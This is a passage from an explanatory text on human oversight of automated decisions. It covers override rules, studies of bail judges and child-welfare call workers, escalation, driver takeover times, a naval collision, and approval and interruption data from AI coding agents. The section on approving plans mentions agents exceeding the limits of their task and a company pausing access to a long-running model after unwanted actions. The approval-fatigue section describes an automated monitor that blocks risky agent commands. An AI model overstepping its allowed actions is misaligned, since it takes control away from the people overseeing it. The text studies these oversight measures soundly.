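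But a reviewer does not have to be better than the algorithm overall if she has different information. In the signal detection model, two independent pieces of evidence with sensitivities d₁ and d₂ have a combined sensitivity of

√(d₁² + d₂²),

provided that she gives each the right weight. Suppose a caseworker has a d′ of 1.90 from the file, and a telephone call to the claimant would give her independent evidence with a d′ of 1.5. Together they give her a d′ of about 2.42. If she still reversed 5% of the right stops, she would catch 78% of the wrong ones instead of 60%. If the claimant only repeated what was in the file, the call would add nothing.

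The office could also divide the work differently. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task from the start, too few to show a clear benefit. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those that did not, but this comparison was also exploratory. The algorithm could compare the wage records, as it does now, and the caseworker could determine what the records don't show, such as whether a payment was a one-off, spending her time on the telephone call instead of checking the algorithm's arithmetic.

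## Giving people the power to override

Suppose a system recommends stopping a claimant's benefit because of their income, and a caseworker learns by phone that the income was a one-off payment. Depending on the office, the caseworker may be able to delay the stop, change the benefit amount, or correct the income figure and rerun the claim, or may only be able to write a note. These powers differ in what they change and for how long, so an office has to decide on each one separately.

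### Six levels of intervention

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes an intervention as an exceptional, temporary change that a user makes to an automated process. It distinguishes six levels, which apply both to continuous control, as in a car that parks itself, and to decisions about separate cases. The office examples and the last column below are not from the article.

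| Level | What the person does | Example in the benefits office | Who might have this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects an output and lets the system decide again later | Holds a stop for two weeks until the employer's letter arrives | Any reviewer |
| 2 | Changes the decision in one case | Reduces the payment by $40 instead of stopping it | Any reviewer |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for one case | Marks an income as a one-off and runs the claim again | A reviewer for data, the systems manager for rules |
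| 4 | Makes such a change to find out what it does | Runs an old claim with a higher income limit to see whether the recommendation changes | Anyone, on a copy of the file |
| 5 | Influences a type of future case for a while | Holds all stops based on one employer's records until the employer has corrected them | The systems manager |
| 6 | Influences several connected cases and watches for side effects | Holds the stops on a family's housing and child benefits together, because one affects the other | The systems manager |

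The levels are ordered by how much mental effort they require, especially for planning. Someone who rejects an output only has to decide when the system should try again, while someone at the sixth level has to foresee how several processes will affect each other. Herrmann derived the order from a theory of how people plan and control their actions, and did not test it.

The order is a poor guide to how much harm an intervention can do. Pausing a whole monthly run is easy but affects hundreds of people, while experimenting on a copy of an old file takes more thought but harms nobody. An office that granted powers strictly by level would therefore restrict some harmless interventions too tightly and some harmful ones too loosely.

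Exploring the system also needs more care in some settings than in others. In one of Herrmann's examples, a plant operator ignores a warning that a pump is about to fail to see whether the prediction is right. She has a spare pump ready. A caseworker should not let a doubtful decision to stop benefits take effect just to test the system, because the claimant has no other money for rent. Herrmann also describes a safer method, in which users raise the warning threshold and check whether the system would still have given the correct warnings in past cases. The benefits office could do the same with old claims.

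### Interventions that end

Herrmann requires that every intervention end after a set time or event, and that everyone it affects be able to see when it starts and stops. For example, trucks that brake automatically to avoid a collision may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch the braking assistant off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant briefly, after which it switches itself back on and signals this to the driver.

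The outcome of an override can be permanent, but any change to the system has to be temporary. If a caseworker continues a payment that the algorithm would have stopped, the claimant keeps the money, but the algorithm treats the next claim as it always has. The caseworker's colleagues also need to know about any hold still in force. Otherwise, one of them might see no stop on a claimant's file and assume the algorithm found nothing wrong.

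An emergency stop ends the whole process, and restarting it can be slow and expensive. People therefore hesitate to use it and let a doubtful process run, or they find unofficial ways around the system. A temporary pause is easier to use, but it is unsuitable for a fault that will outlast it. If a faulty data import has caused half of this month's stops, a one-day pause only delays the wrong stops by a day. The system should instead stay off until somebody has confirmed the repair.

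Reconfiguration changes the system permanently. Herrmann illustrates this with an office coffee machine that has a knob for more water. If the knob affects only one cup, the next person still gets the usual coffee, but if it changes the setting permanently, everyone after that gets weaker coffee, perhaps without knowing why. Still, when nearly everybody turns the knob, someone should change the setting. Likewise, if a fraud program wrongly suspects almost everyone with dual citizenship, caseworkers should not have to clear them one at a time for years.

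To notice such patterns, the organisation has to record interventions and the reasons for them. Herrmann wants staff to discuss these records and people with the relevant expertise to check permanent changes before they take effect. His proposal has not yet been fully tested. He found single functions of this kind, such as the party mode of a heating system, but no complete interface that offers all the suitable levels.

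### Choices in an override rule

Managers have to decide who may make which changes and under what conditions. For example, a reviewer in the benefits office could have full power over her own files, while only the systems manager could put a group of future stops on hold. According to Herrmann, many employees will only dare to reject an output if their organisation backs them.

A rule can also make it easier to override the algorithm in one direction than in the other. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A call worker can order an investigation on her own even if the score is low, but she needs a supervisor's approval to drop a case with one of the highest scores. This makes sense if missing a child in danger is worse than investigating a family without cause. In the benefits office, where wrongly stopping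 a payment probably does more harm than wrongly making one, the rule should favour the claimant. A reviewer could continue a payment alone but would need a second signature to stop one that the algorithm had let through.

Requirements to give reasons vary widely. Bail judges in Kentucky could reject a recommendation by saying a few words on the telephone, such as "flight risk". Judges in Virginia had to justify a sentence in writing only if it fell outside the range in the state's guidelines. When Virginia began to recommend alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders, it added these to the permitted sentences but kept the old range, so judges could reject the new recommendation without explaining why. A useful record would include the fact that decided the case and where to find it, such as "one-off payment, employer's letter, page 14". Overrides and acceptances should require equally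 short records, so that agreeing is not the easier choice.

Requiring a supervisor to approve overrides can catch bad ones, but it can also discourage good ones. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 recommendations to stop a payment, of which 20 are wrong. She reverses 12 of the wrong stops and 4 of the right ones, which leaves 8 wrong stops and 4 wrong payments, or 12 mistakes in total. A supervisor who approves 90% of her good overrides and half of her bad ones would reduce the total to about 11. If the extra step also deters the reviewer from making a quarter of her overrides, the total rises to about 13, which is worse than having no supervisor. The supervisor also never sees the wrong stops that the reviewer accepted.

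A rule should bar overrides when a person needs more time to notice the problem, decide and act than is left before the harm. In an experiment that Fitts and colleagues cited, disoriented pilots needed 1.55 seconds on average just to begin a correction. If a truck's braking assistant brakes one second before a collision, a driver who cancels the braking is acting on reflex. But she knows in advance that a busy junction is coming, so the rule could let her decide before she reaches it, while she has time to think, to suspend the assistant for a minute. Herrmann would also let the system end an intervention that is becoming dangerous.

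Banning overrides when a decision must be made in seconds is justified only if the system is more reliable than the person in that time. Such a ban does not justify barring overrides in an office where a payment can continue until Monday.

### Call workers with faulty scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County gave researchers a rare chance to see how people respond to wrong scores in real decisions. The county's tool, introduced in August 2016, uses administrative records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another call, and shows the call worker a score from 1 to 20. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed some scores that were too high or too low, though most were equal or close to the correct score.

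De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with what call workers had seen and done. They analysed 11,802 cases, leaving out those the county had to investigate by law. Call workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57% of the cases it flagged by mistake.

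They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and around 30% of the others. The investigations suggest this was more than luck. Of these investigated cases, the county later provided services in over half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Scores that were too high made a clear difference only in the top group.

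The call workers could hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which were correct even where the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both are likely reasons for the result, but could not test them separately. They also wonder whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

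It is also unclear whether the call workers noticed the fault. A worker who reads the file and forms her own view will depart from a faulty score more often than from a correct one, even if she doesn't know the tool is broken. This protects the child in that case, but it doesn't get the tool repaired. The tool did not show the data behind its score. Showing that data might have exposed the fault, or persuaded call workers that they no longer needed to open the records.

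### Bail judges and the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a much less favourable result for bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges decided whether defendants should wait for their trial in jail, and an algorithm recommended release or detention. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

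The law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Angelova and colleagues call either outcome misconduct. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer risky people, so the researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants.

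Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so the data for this comparison are incomplete. The researchers filled the gap with estimates. The court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants, but they released different shares of them. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the whole group were released. They repeated this for different risk scores to estimate the algorithm's results at each judge's release rate.

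They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been with the algorithm. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though the margin of error runs from roughly 40% to 97%.

The judges in the study were poor at picking out the risky defendants. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people they released, but would have been an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. There was misconduct in about 13 of every 100 cases, compared with almost 15 if nobody had been detained.

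The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They did not override it significantly more or less often than their colleagues, and they used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way. The difference seems to come from how they used information in the file that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

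A city could not easily use this result to decide which judges may override. Experience, gender and political party did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably. Teaching all the judges which facts matter might be more practical.

### Why discretion helped in one place and hurt in the other

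De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether call workers departed from a score more often when it was faulty, not whether they beat a tool that was working properly. Most of the bail judges failed that second, harder test. Both groups might have passed the first test and failed the second.

The call workers also had more opportunity to investigate a case, which makes a power to override more useful. They heard about the family from the caller and could search hundreds of items in the original records. The bail judges generally decided from a short report before the hearing. The hearing usually took less than five minutes over a video link, and the judge typically asked no questions. The judges had some information that the algorithm did not use, but little opportunity to check it or add to it.

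Virginia's experience shows that people may also override because they have a different goal. From July 2002, its courts used a risk score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. The state recommended that the lowest-risk quarter receive an alternative to the usual jail or prison sentence, such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff, who got this recommendation, with those just above it. Those below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

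Age explains part of this, because young people reoffend more often and so get high scores, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The score raised young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the rise would have been 15 points. In the later journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

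A judge who gives a lenient sentence to a nineteen-year-old with a high risk score may agree with the algorithm about the risk but think he deserves a second chance. Such a decision should not be counted as a prediction error. But in the courts that responded most to the score, racial gaps in sentencing grew, partly because judges used the same discretion to be more lenient towards White defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. An override rule should therefore specify which reasons are acceptable, and somebody should check who benefits from the exceptions.

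### When following the algorithm is safer

People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail cases in Kentucky. Judges there could already learn whether an algorithm rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The way the algorithm calculated risk did not change. If the recommendation affected judges only by giving them information, those who already knew the risk level should have decided as before.

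Instead, lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 50% relative to high-risk cases, which had no recommendation. The law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had not done before. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

In Albright's model, a judge demands money if

P(m)·B > P(d)·D.

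P(m) is the chance of misconduct if she is lenient, and B is the blame she would get for it. P(d) is the chance that demanding money keeps the defendant in jail, and D is how bad that would be for her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P(m) is 0.15, B is 10, P(d) is 0.5 and D is 2. Then P(m) × B is 1.5 and P(d) × D is 1, so she demands money. If a recommendation lets her share the blame and B falls to 5, P(m) × B drops to 0.75 and she becomes lenient, although her view of the defendant has not changed.

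Albright's results fit this explanation, but the study did not measure blame, and judges may simply have respected the legislature's wishes. The study also shows that judges became more lenient, not that they decided better. Stevenson and Doleac suggest a similar explanation for the sentencing of sex offenders in Virginia. The risk score there could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, yet sentences became shorter on average, perhaps because judges could use a low score to defend a lenient sentence against political criticism.

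When following a recommendation protects people from blame, they can feel exposed if they reject it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a follow-up study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Public scrutiny made the judges more compliant without noticeably improving their decisions.

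NarxCare, the opioid score that doctors in many American states have to consult, is a more severe case. A doctor may prescribe despite a high score, but she risks prosecution if she does, which gives her a strong personal reason not to override it. In Albright's model, a high score raises B, even if the doctor knows that the patient needs the drug. If she refuses, the patient suffers at home, and a prosecutor is unlikely to hear about it.

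Doctors in this position may rarely override a high score, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the scores are right. To check the scores, a health authority could ask independent doctors to examine a sample of the patients who were refused. It could also require doctors to record their reasons for refusing as well as for prescribing, or let a second doctor confirm a prescription so that no doctor has to defend it alone.

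### What an override rate can and cannot show

Override rates are easy to collect, so managers may use them to judge reviewers. Let p again be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she reverses. Her override rate is then

R = p·h + (1 − p)·f.

A manager who knows only the override rate, R, cannot work out the other three numbers. In the example of 100 files with 20 errors, the careful reviewer overrides 12 of the 20 wrong outputs (h = 0.6) and 4 of the 80 right ones (f = 0.05), or 16 in total. That leaves 12 mistakes, compared with 20 from the algorithm alone. A reviewer who picked 16 files at random would have the same override rate, but on average she would reverse about 3 wrong outputs and 13 right ones, leaving about 30 mistakes.

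A low rate is just as ambiguous:

| | Errors in 100 files | Overrides | Errors she accepts | Right outputs she reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 20 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Careless reviewer | 20 | About 2 | 18 | 0.4 |
| Perfect reviewer of a better system | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The careless reviewer corrects 10% of the errors and reverses 0.5% of the correct outputs, so she makes 2.4 overrides on average. On a monthly report, she looks the same as the perfect reviewer. Checking the overrides hardly helps to tell them apart, because most of hers are justified too.

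The reviewers differ in the outputs they accepted. About 18% of the careless reviewer's are wrong, and none of the perfect reviewer's are. A second person who thoroughly examined 20 of the careless reviewer's accepted files, chosen at random, would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one error. She would need more time than an ordinary review allows, and perhaps a telephone call to the claimant. If she worked only as well as the careful reviewer, she would wrongly object to about one in 20 of the perfect reviewer's files. She should not know what the first reviewer decided, because she may simply agree.

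Together, two other measurements can show a manager whether the override rate is low because the system is good or because the reviewer misses things. Thoroughly checking randomly chosen outputs before anyone reviews them gives an estimate of p, which is 20% for one system and 2% for the other. Planting errors gives a direct estimate of h. The computer's record of which documents the reviewer opened is easier to collect but less informative, because she may open a letter without reading it.

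An office needs the same measurements before it sets a target for overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation hired worse employees. Among the bail judges, the override rate was not significantly related to performance. Demanding fewer overrides might have improved the hiring decisions, but there was little reason to expect it to improve the judges' decisions. It could also have discouraged overrides by the few judges whose overrides were better than the algorithm's recommendations.

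## Escalation, handover and requests for approval

If an algorithm stops five payments in a month through the same mistake, a reviewer can restore them, but the algorithm will make the mistake again. To get the cause fixed, she has to escalate the pattern to someone who can change the system. She also has to escalate individual cases that she lacks the knowledge or authority to decide.

### The steps of an escalation

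Suppose a reviewer cannot tell whether a claimant's foreign pension counts as income. She sends the question to the office's legal officer.

| Step | In the benefits office | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | She must escalate any rule she cannot interpret | Her instructions say "where appropriate", so she guesses |
| Recipient | The legal officer, or a named deputy | The question goes to a shared mailbox, and everyone expects someone else to answer |
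| Information | The pension letter, the rule and her question | She forwards 60 pages without saying what she wants to know |
| Deadline | Thursday, because the payment is due on Friday | He answers the following week |
| Default | The payment continues until he answers | The payment stops because he was on holiday |
| Report back | He tells her the answer and which other claims it applies to | She never hears, and guesses next time |

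A trigger can be too strict as well as too vague. Under the model role description, each reviewer reports a mistake once she has found it in five files in a month. Suppose a mistake affects 20 of the 500 recommended stops, three reviewers each read 100 files chosen at random, and they spot the mistake 60% of the time. Together they will find about seven cases, but each will find only two or three. The chance that any one of them reaches five is about 24%, while the chance that their combined total reaches five is about 90%. The trigger should therefore depend on the office's total, which the software can count if reviewers record their reasons in a form it can sort.

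The person who receives an escalation must be reachable and must have something to add. At Notre-Dame, the employee who had received the fire alarm called his manager, who did not pick up. A named deputy might have saved time. In Reno, Officer Jager reached his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest but apparently gave him no new evidence about who the man was.

The information the reviewer should pass on depends on what she is asking for. If she wants a rule explained, her own reading of it may help the legal officer see where she is stuck. But she should leave out her own view when she wants a second opinion on whether a claimant is telling the truth.

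The default action while a request is pending determines who suffers from a late answer. If the payment stops until the legal officer answers, the claimant bears the cost and the office may not notice. If it continues, the office bears the cost, so its managers have a reason to press him for an answer. A hospital could not choose its default this way, because a patient may be harmed whether treatment goes ahead or waits.

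People who never hear what happened to their reports have little reason to keep writing them. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' three-month study had this problem, partly because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before the comments could change an assistant that students were using. Faas and colleagues conclude that redesigning the screen cannot make up for a missing connection between overseers' reports and the system's behavior. Even when a repair takes months, the office can let the reviewer know who read her report and what they decided.

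Gaube and colleagues give unclear escalation as an example of a risk that oversight can itself create. Their template covers escalation procedures and pathways but has no separate entry for the deadline or the default, so an office that uses it should add both.

### Three levels of oversight

Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three levels of oversight:

- **Real-time oversight** corrects or halts single outputs before they do harm.
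- **Systemic oversight** repairs whatever produces the errors. This can mean retraining or redesigning the system, or changing the task, the staff or the organisation around it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties.

In one hospital example, radiologists correct individual reports and a clinical safety officer looks for patterns. A committee can then restrict the program to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend the program for the affected conditions, inform the hospital's digital team and report the problem to the vendor. A compliance officer can use patient reports to require retraining.

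Decisions at higher levels need more evidence. One letter from an employer is enough to restore one payment, but it would be rash to retrain an algorithm because of it. The higher levels therefore depend on reports from below. Gaube and colleagues describe two kinds of message between levels: a request for someone to intervene, and information that helps another level judge a risk. The two are easy to confuse. If a radiologist thinks she has asked for a repair but the safety officer files her message as information, both will believe they have done their jobs and nobody will fix the program.

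One person can also work at several levels, which is convenient in a small office but can block an escalation. If the systems manager chose the algorithm, she may be slow to accept that it is faulty. Reviewers then need a second route, for example to the office manager.

### One error, from an override to a suspension

Suppose a payroll data supplier changes its file format, and one-off payments start to arrive labelled as monthly income. In this month's run, the mislabelling causes 20 of the 500 recommended stops, and all 20 are wrong.

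On the first Monday, a reviewer opens one of these files, finds the employer's letter and continues the payment. She records the reason as "one-off payment, labelled monthly". Her decision is real-time oversight and protects only this claimant.

Eight days later, the reviewers have recorded this reason five times between them. The software sends the five files to the systems manager. She searches the other recommendations for the same label and finds 15 more, eight of them in files nobody was going to read. She puts all 15 on hold and lets the rest of the run continue. A narrow hold makes sense because nearly every stop in this group is wrong, while the algorithm seems to be working normally elsewhere. She tells the reviewers what she has done and asks the supplier to correct the format.

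She also discovers that the office stopped 12 payments for the same reason last month. Holding future stops does not help these claimants. The error has now reached the compliance level, and the legal officer decides that the office must repay them and explain what went wrong. He also finds that the contract gives the supplier ten days to correct faulty data.

The ten days pass without a repair, and in that time staff thoroughly check 50 of the remaining stops, chosen at random. They find that 20 are wrong. They would have expected about ten, and chance alone would rarely produce 20. The systems manager can no longer tell which stops the fault affects, so a narrow hold will not work. The office manager suspends the algorithm, and payments continue unless a caseworker decides otherwise.

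If 60% of the recommended stops are still right, the office will keep making about 300 payments that it should stop while the algorithm is suspended, apart from those its staff can find by hand. A manager who first thinks about this on the day may put off the decision to suspend. The office should therefore settle in advance who can suspend the algorithm, what the staff will do in the meantime and what evidence would end the suspension. It could require the repaired system to handle the 20 original files correctly and then pass a random check of its next run before any new stop takes effect.

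### How long drivers need to take over

In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself until it reaches a situation it cannot handle, then asks the driver to take over. The driver may have only seconds to do so. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They don't count putting a hand back on the wheel, because it is closer to a reflex.

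The average was 2.72 seconds in an earlier analysis of 520 cases that they cite, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers gave a shorter average of 1.14 seconds, possibly because the people in those cars were expecting to intervene. Tesla's Autopilot left the drivers less than 1.14 seconds in the sixteen crashes mentioned earlier.

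A designer who relies on the average will leave slower drivers without enough time. In one experiment, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for data with a few very high values, about 8% needed more than the 7 seconds that many studies allow. These drivers were not facing an emergency and might have reacted faster in one. In another experiment, heavy traffic raised young drivers' average from 2.58 seconds to 3.52, while a phone conversation in light traffic raised it only to 2.76.

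A driver who has started to steer still needs time to avoid the obstacle. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time that the car allows into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer.

In studies that recommended a time budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 290 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds, so it has to detect its limits well before it reaches them. One group of researchers tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset limit.

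Liang and colleagues propose that giving drivers more time to take over improves the takeover up to a point, after which its quality slowly declines, because drivers may find a very early request inefficient or mistake it for a false alarm. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured the exact shape of the curve. It would explain why no fixed time budget suits every situation. In one study, drivers given 7 seconds had a poor grasp of their surroundings, while in another, 7 seconds was considered too long at 80 km/h. Liang and colleagues would like cars to predict how long each driver needs and add a suitable buffer, which would also have to cover any error in the prediction.

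Researchers disagree about what counts as a good takeover. Some rate takeovers by how far the driver stays from a collision, but a driver can achieve this by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may reduce trust in the car. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes research in which drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but did not always take over sooner or more safely. Mental load and stress seemed to affect takeover quality more than awareness did. Displaying a lot of information during a handover could therefore make it harder.

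### Who was steering the USS John S. McCain?

People can also have enough time to take over and still not know who has control. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the busy Singapore Strait. The helmsman was handling both the steering and the throttles. According to Professional Mariner, the commander ordered the crew to divide the work so that it would not overwhelm the helmsman. The helmsman would keep the steering, and a sailor at the next console, called the lee helm, would take the throttles.

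During the transfer, the crew accidentally moved the steering to the lee helm. They also separated the port and starboard throttle controls (Naval Safety Command, *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*). The helmsman could no longer steer and believed the ship had lost its steering. The steering worked throughout, but from the lee helm, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*.

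While the crew tried to regain control, the mismatched throttles and a brief rudder movement from another steering station helped turn the destroyer into the tanker's path. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* reports that the ships collided within three minutes of the turn. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

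The crew was steering in a backup mode without the usual safeguard against accidental transfers. WorkBoat quotes the NTSB as calling the transfer "unilateral", which suggests that one console could take control without confirmation at the other. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between consoles, according to the findings listed by PassageMaker. Several sailors on watch had come from a ship with significantly different steering controls. The NTSB also blamed the design of the touch screens, which the Navy later decided to replace with mechanical controls. But the NTSB named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause, because it had led to the inadequate training and procedures. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the sailors made their mistakes in real time, but the Navy could have prevented them at the systemic level.

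A safer procedure would have one sailor offer control and the other confirm it, with both screens showing who has it. Escalated files need a similar procedure, because a reviewer may think she has handed a claim to the legal officer while he thinks he has only given advice. She should remain responsible for the claim until he accepts it, and the file should show who is responsible.

### When agents ask and users interrupt

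An AI agent can stop to ask its user for a decision, and the user can stop the agent and take over. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often each happens in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

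Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

This is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. Someone who is asked to approve every action can refuse one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. An interruption rate, like an override rate, does not measure how many mistakes the user missed.

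The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. When the agent stopped itself, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and asked for approval or confirmation in 11%. Such questions work like deferral and have the same weakness, since an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

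*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee such agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the results. They sometimes watched the agent work, but rarely closely. Most gave it small tasks that they could check afterwards, and some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

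This makes it harder to treat interruptions as evidence of monitoring. In Anthropic's data, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without following the agent's individual steps. Interrupting also did not always help. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so she had to stop it, rewrite her instructions and start again.

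Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and people who now leave agents running for hours may oversee them differently. Still, the interviews show what people were paying attention to while the agent worked, which usage data cannot show.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means people give less thought to each request as requests pile up. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

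Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in only 143 cases (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic compared the testers with its auto mode, in which a second program checks each action and blocks risky ones. The program blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, barely more than the program alone.

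Anthropic ran this comparison to support a product it was about to make the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the program blocks harmless ones. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), who writes about software, agrees that people cannot safely approve an endless stream of requests, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

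In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the checking program blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. She may not have looked at the work for an hour, and she has to take over just when the agent keeps attempting actions that the program classifies as dangerous. She needs to know what the agent was trying to do and why the program blocked it, so a bare request to approve the next command is not enough.

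### Approving steps, plans or outcomes

A user can approve each step, approve a plan before the work starts, or check the outcome when it ends. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They probably read plans more carefully, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. Correcting a mistake in a plan takes little work, because the agent has not done anything yet.

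An agent may not follow its plan. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Even so, several developers judged the finished work largely by the agent's plan, which was easier to read than the code.

Checking the outcome shows what the agent produced, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent an email. It is also slow, because the developers found an agent's code harder to understand than their own and had to review it again after every correction. Many relied on automatic tests, but a test can only find the kinds of mistake its author thought of, and the agent sometimes writes the tests itself. How closely the developers checked depended on what they were building. One read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run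 wild" on prototypes.

Approving each step gives the user a last chance to prevent harm, but it causes the most fatigue. The agent makes far fewer requests if it asks only before steps that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its models take through its public programming interface are irreversible, so an agent with that share would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. The estimate comes from Claude's classification of single actions, so it may miss harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. Agents can also exceed the limits of their task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after unwanted actions, then restored limited access with more monitoring and user control.

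The three kinds of approval can be combined. Suppose the benefits office uses an agent to collect missing records and prepare decisions. A caseworker could approve its plan for each claim, including which records it will request. The agent would have no access to the payment system, so only the caseworker could change a payment. Afterwards, a colleague would compare a random sample of the agent's summaries with the original documents, because nobody can tell from a summary alone what the agent left out. The office would still have to list the steps that need separate approval, and some are easy to overlook. For example, an employer who receives a letter asking about a claimant's wages may learn from it that the claimant receives benefits, and the office cannot undo that disclosure.

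## Who answers for the decision, and what the law requires

Suppose the benefits office's agent writes to an employer and reveals that an employee claims benefits. A caseworker approved the agent's plan, the office chose the agent, and a software company built it. The caseworker is the easiest to blame because her name is on the approval.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, but this protects the system at the operator's expense.

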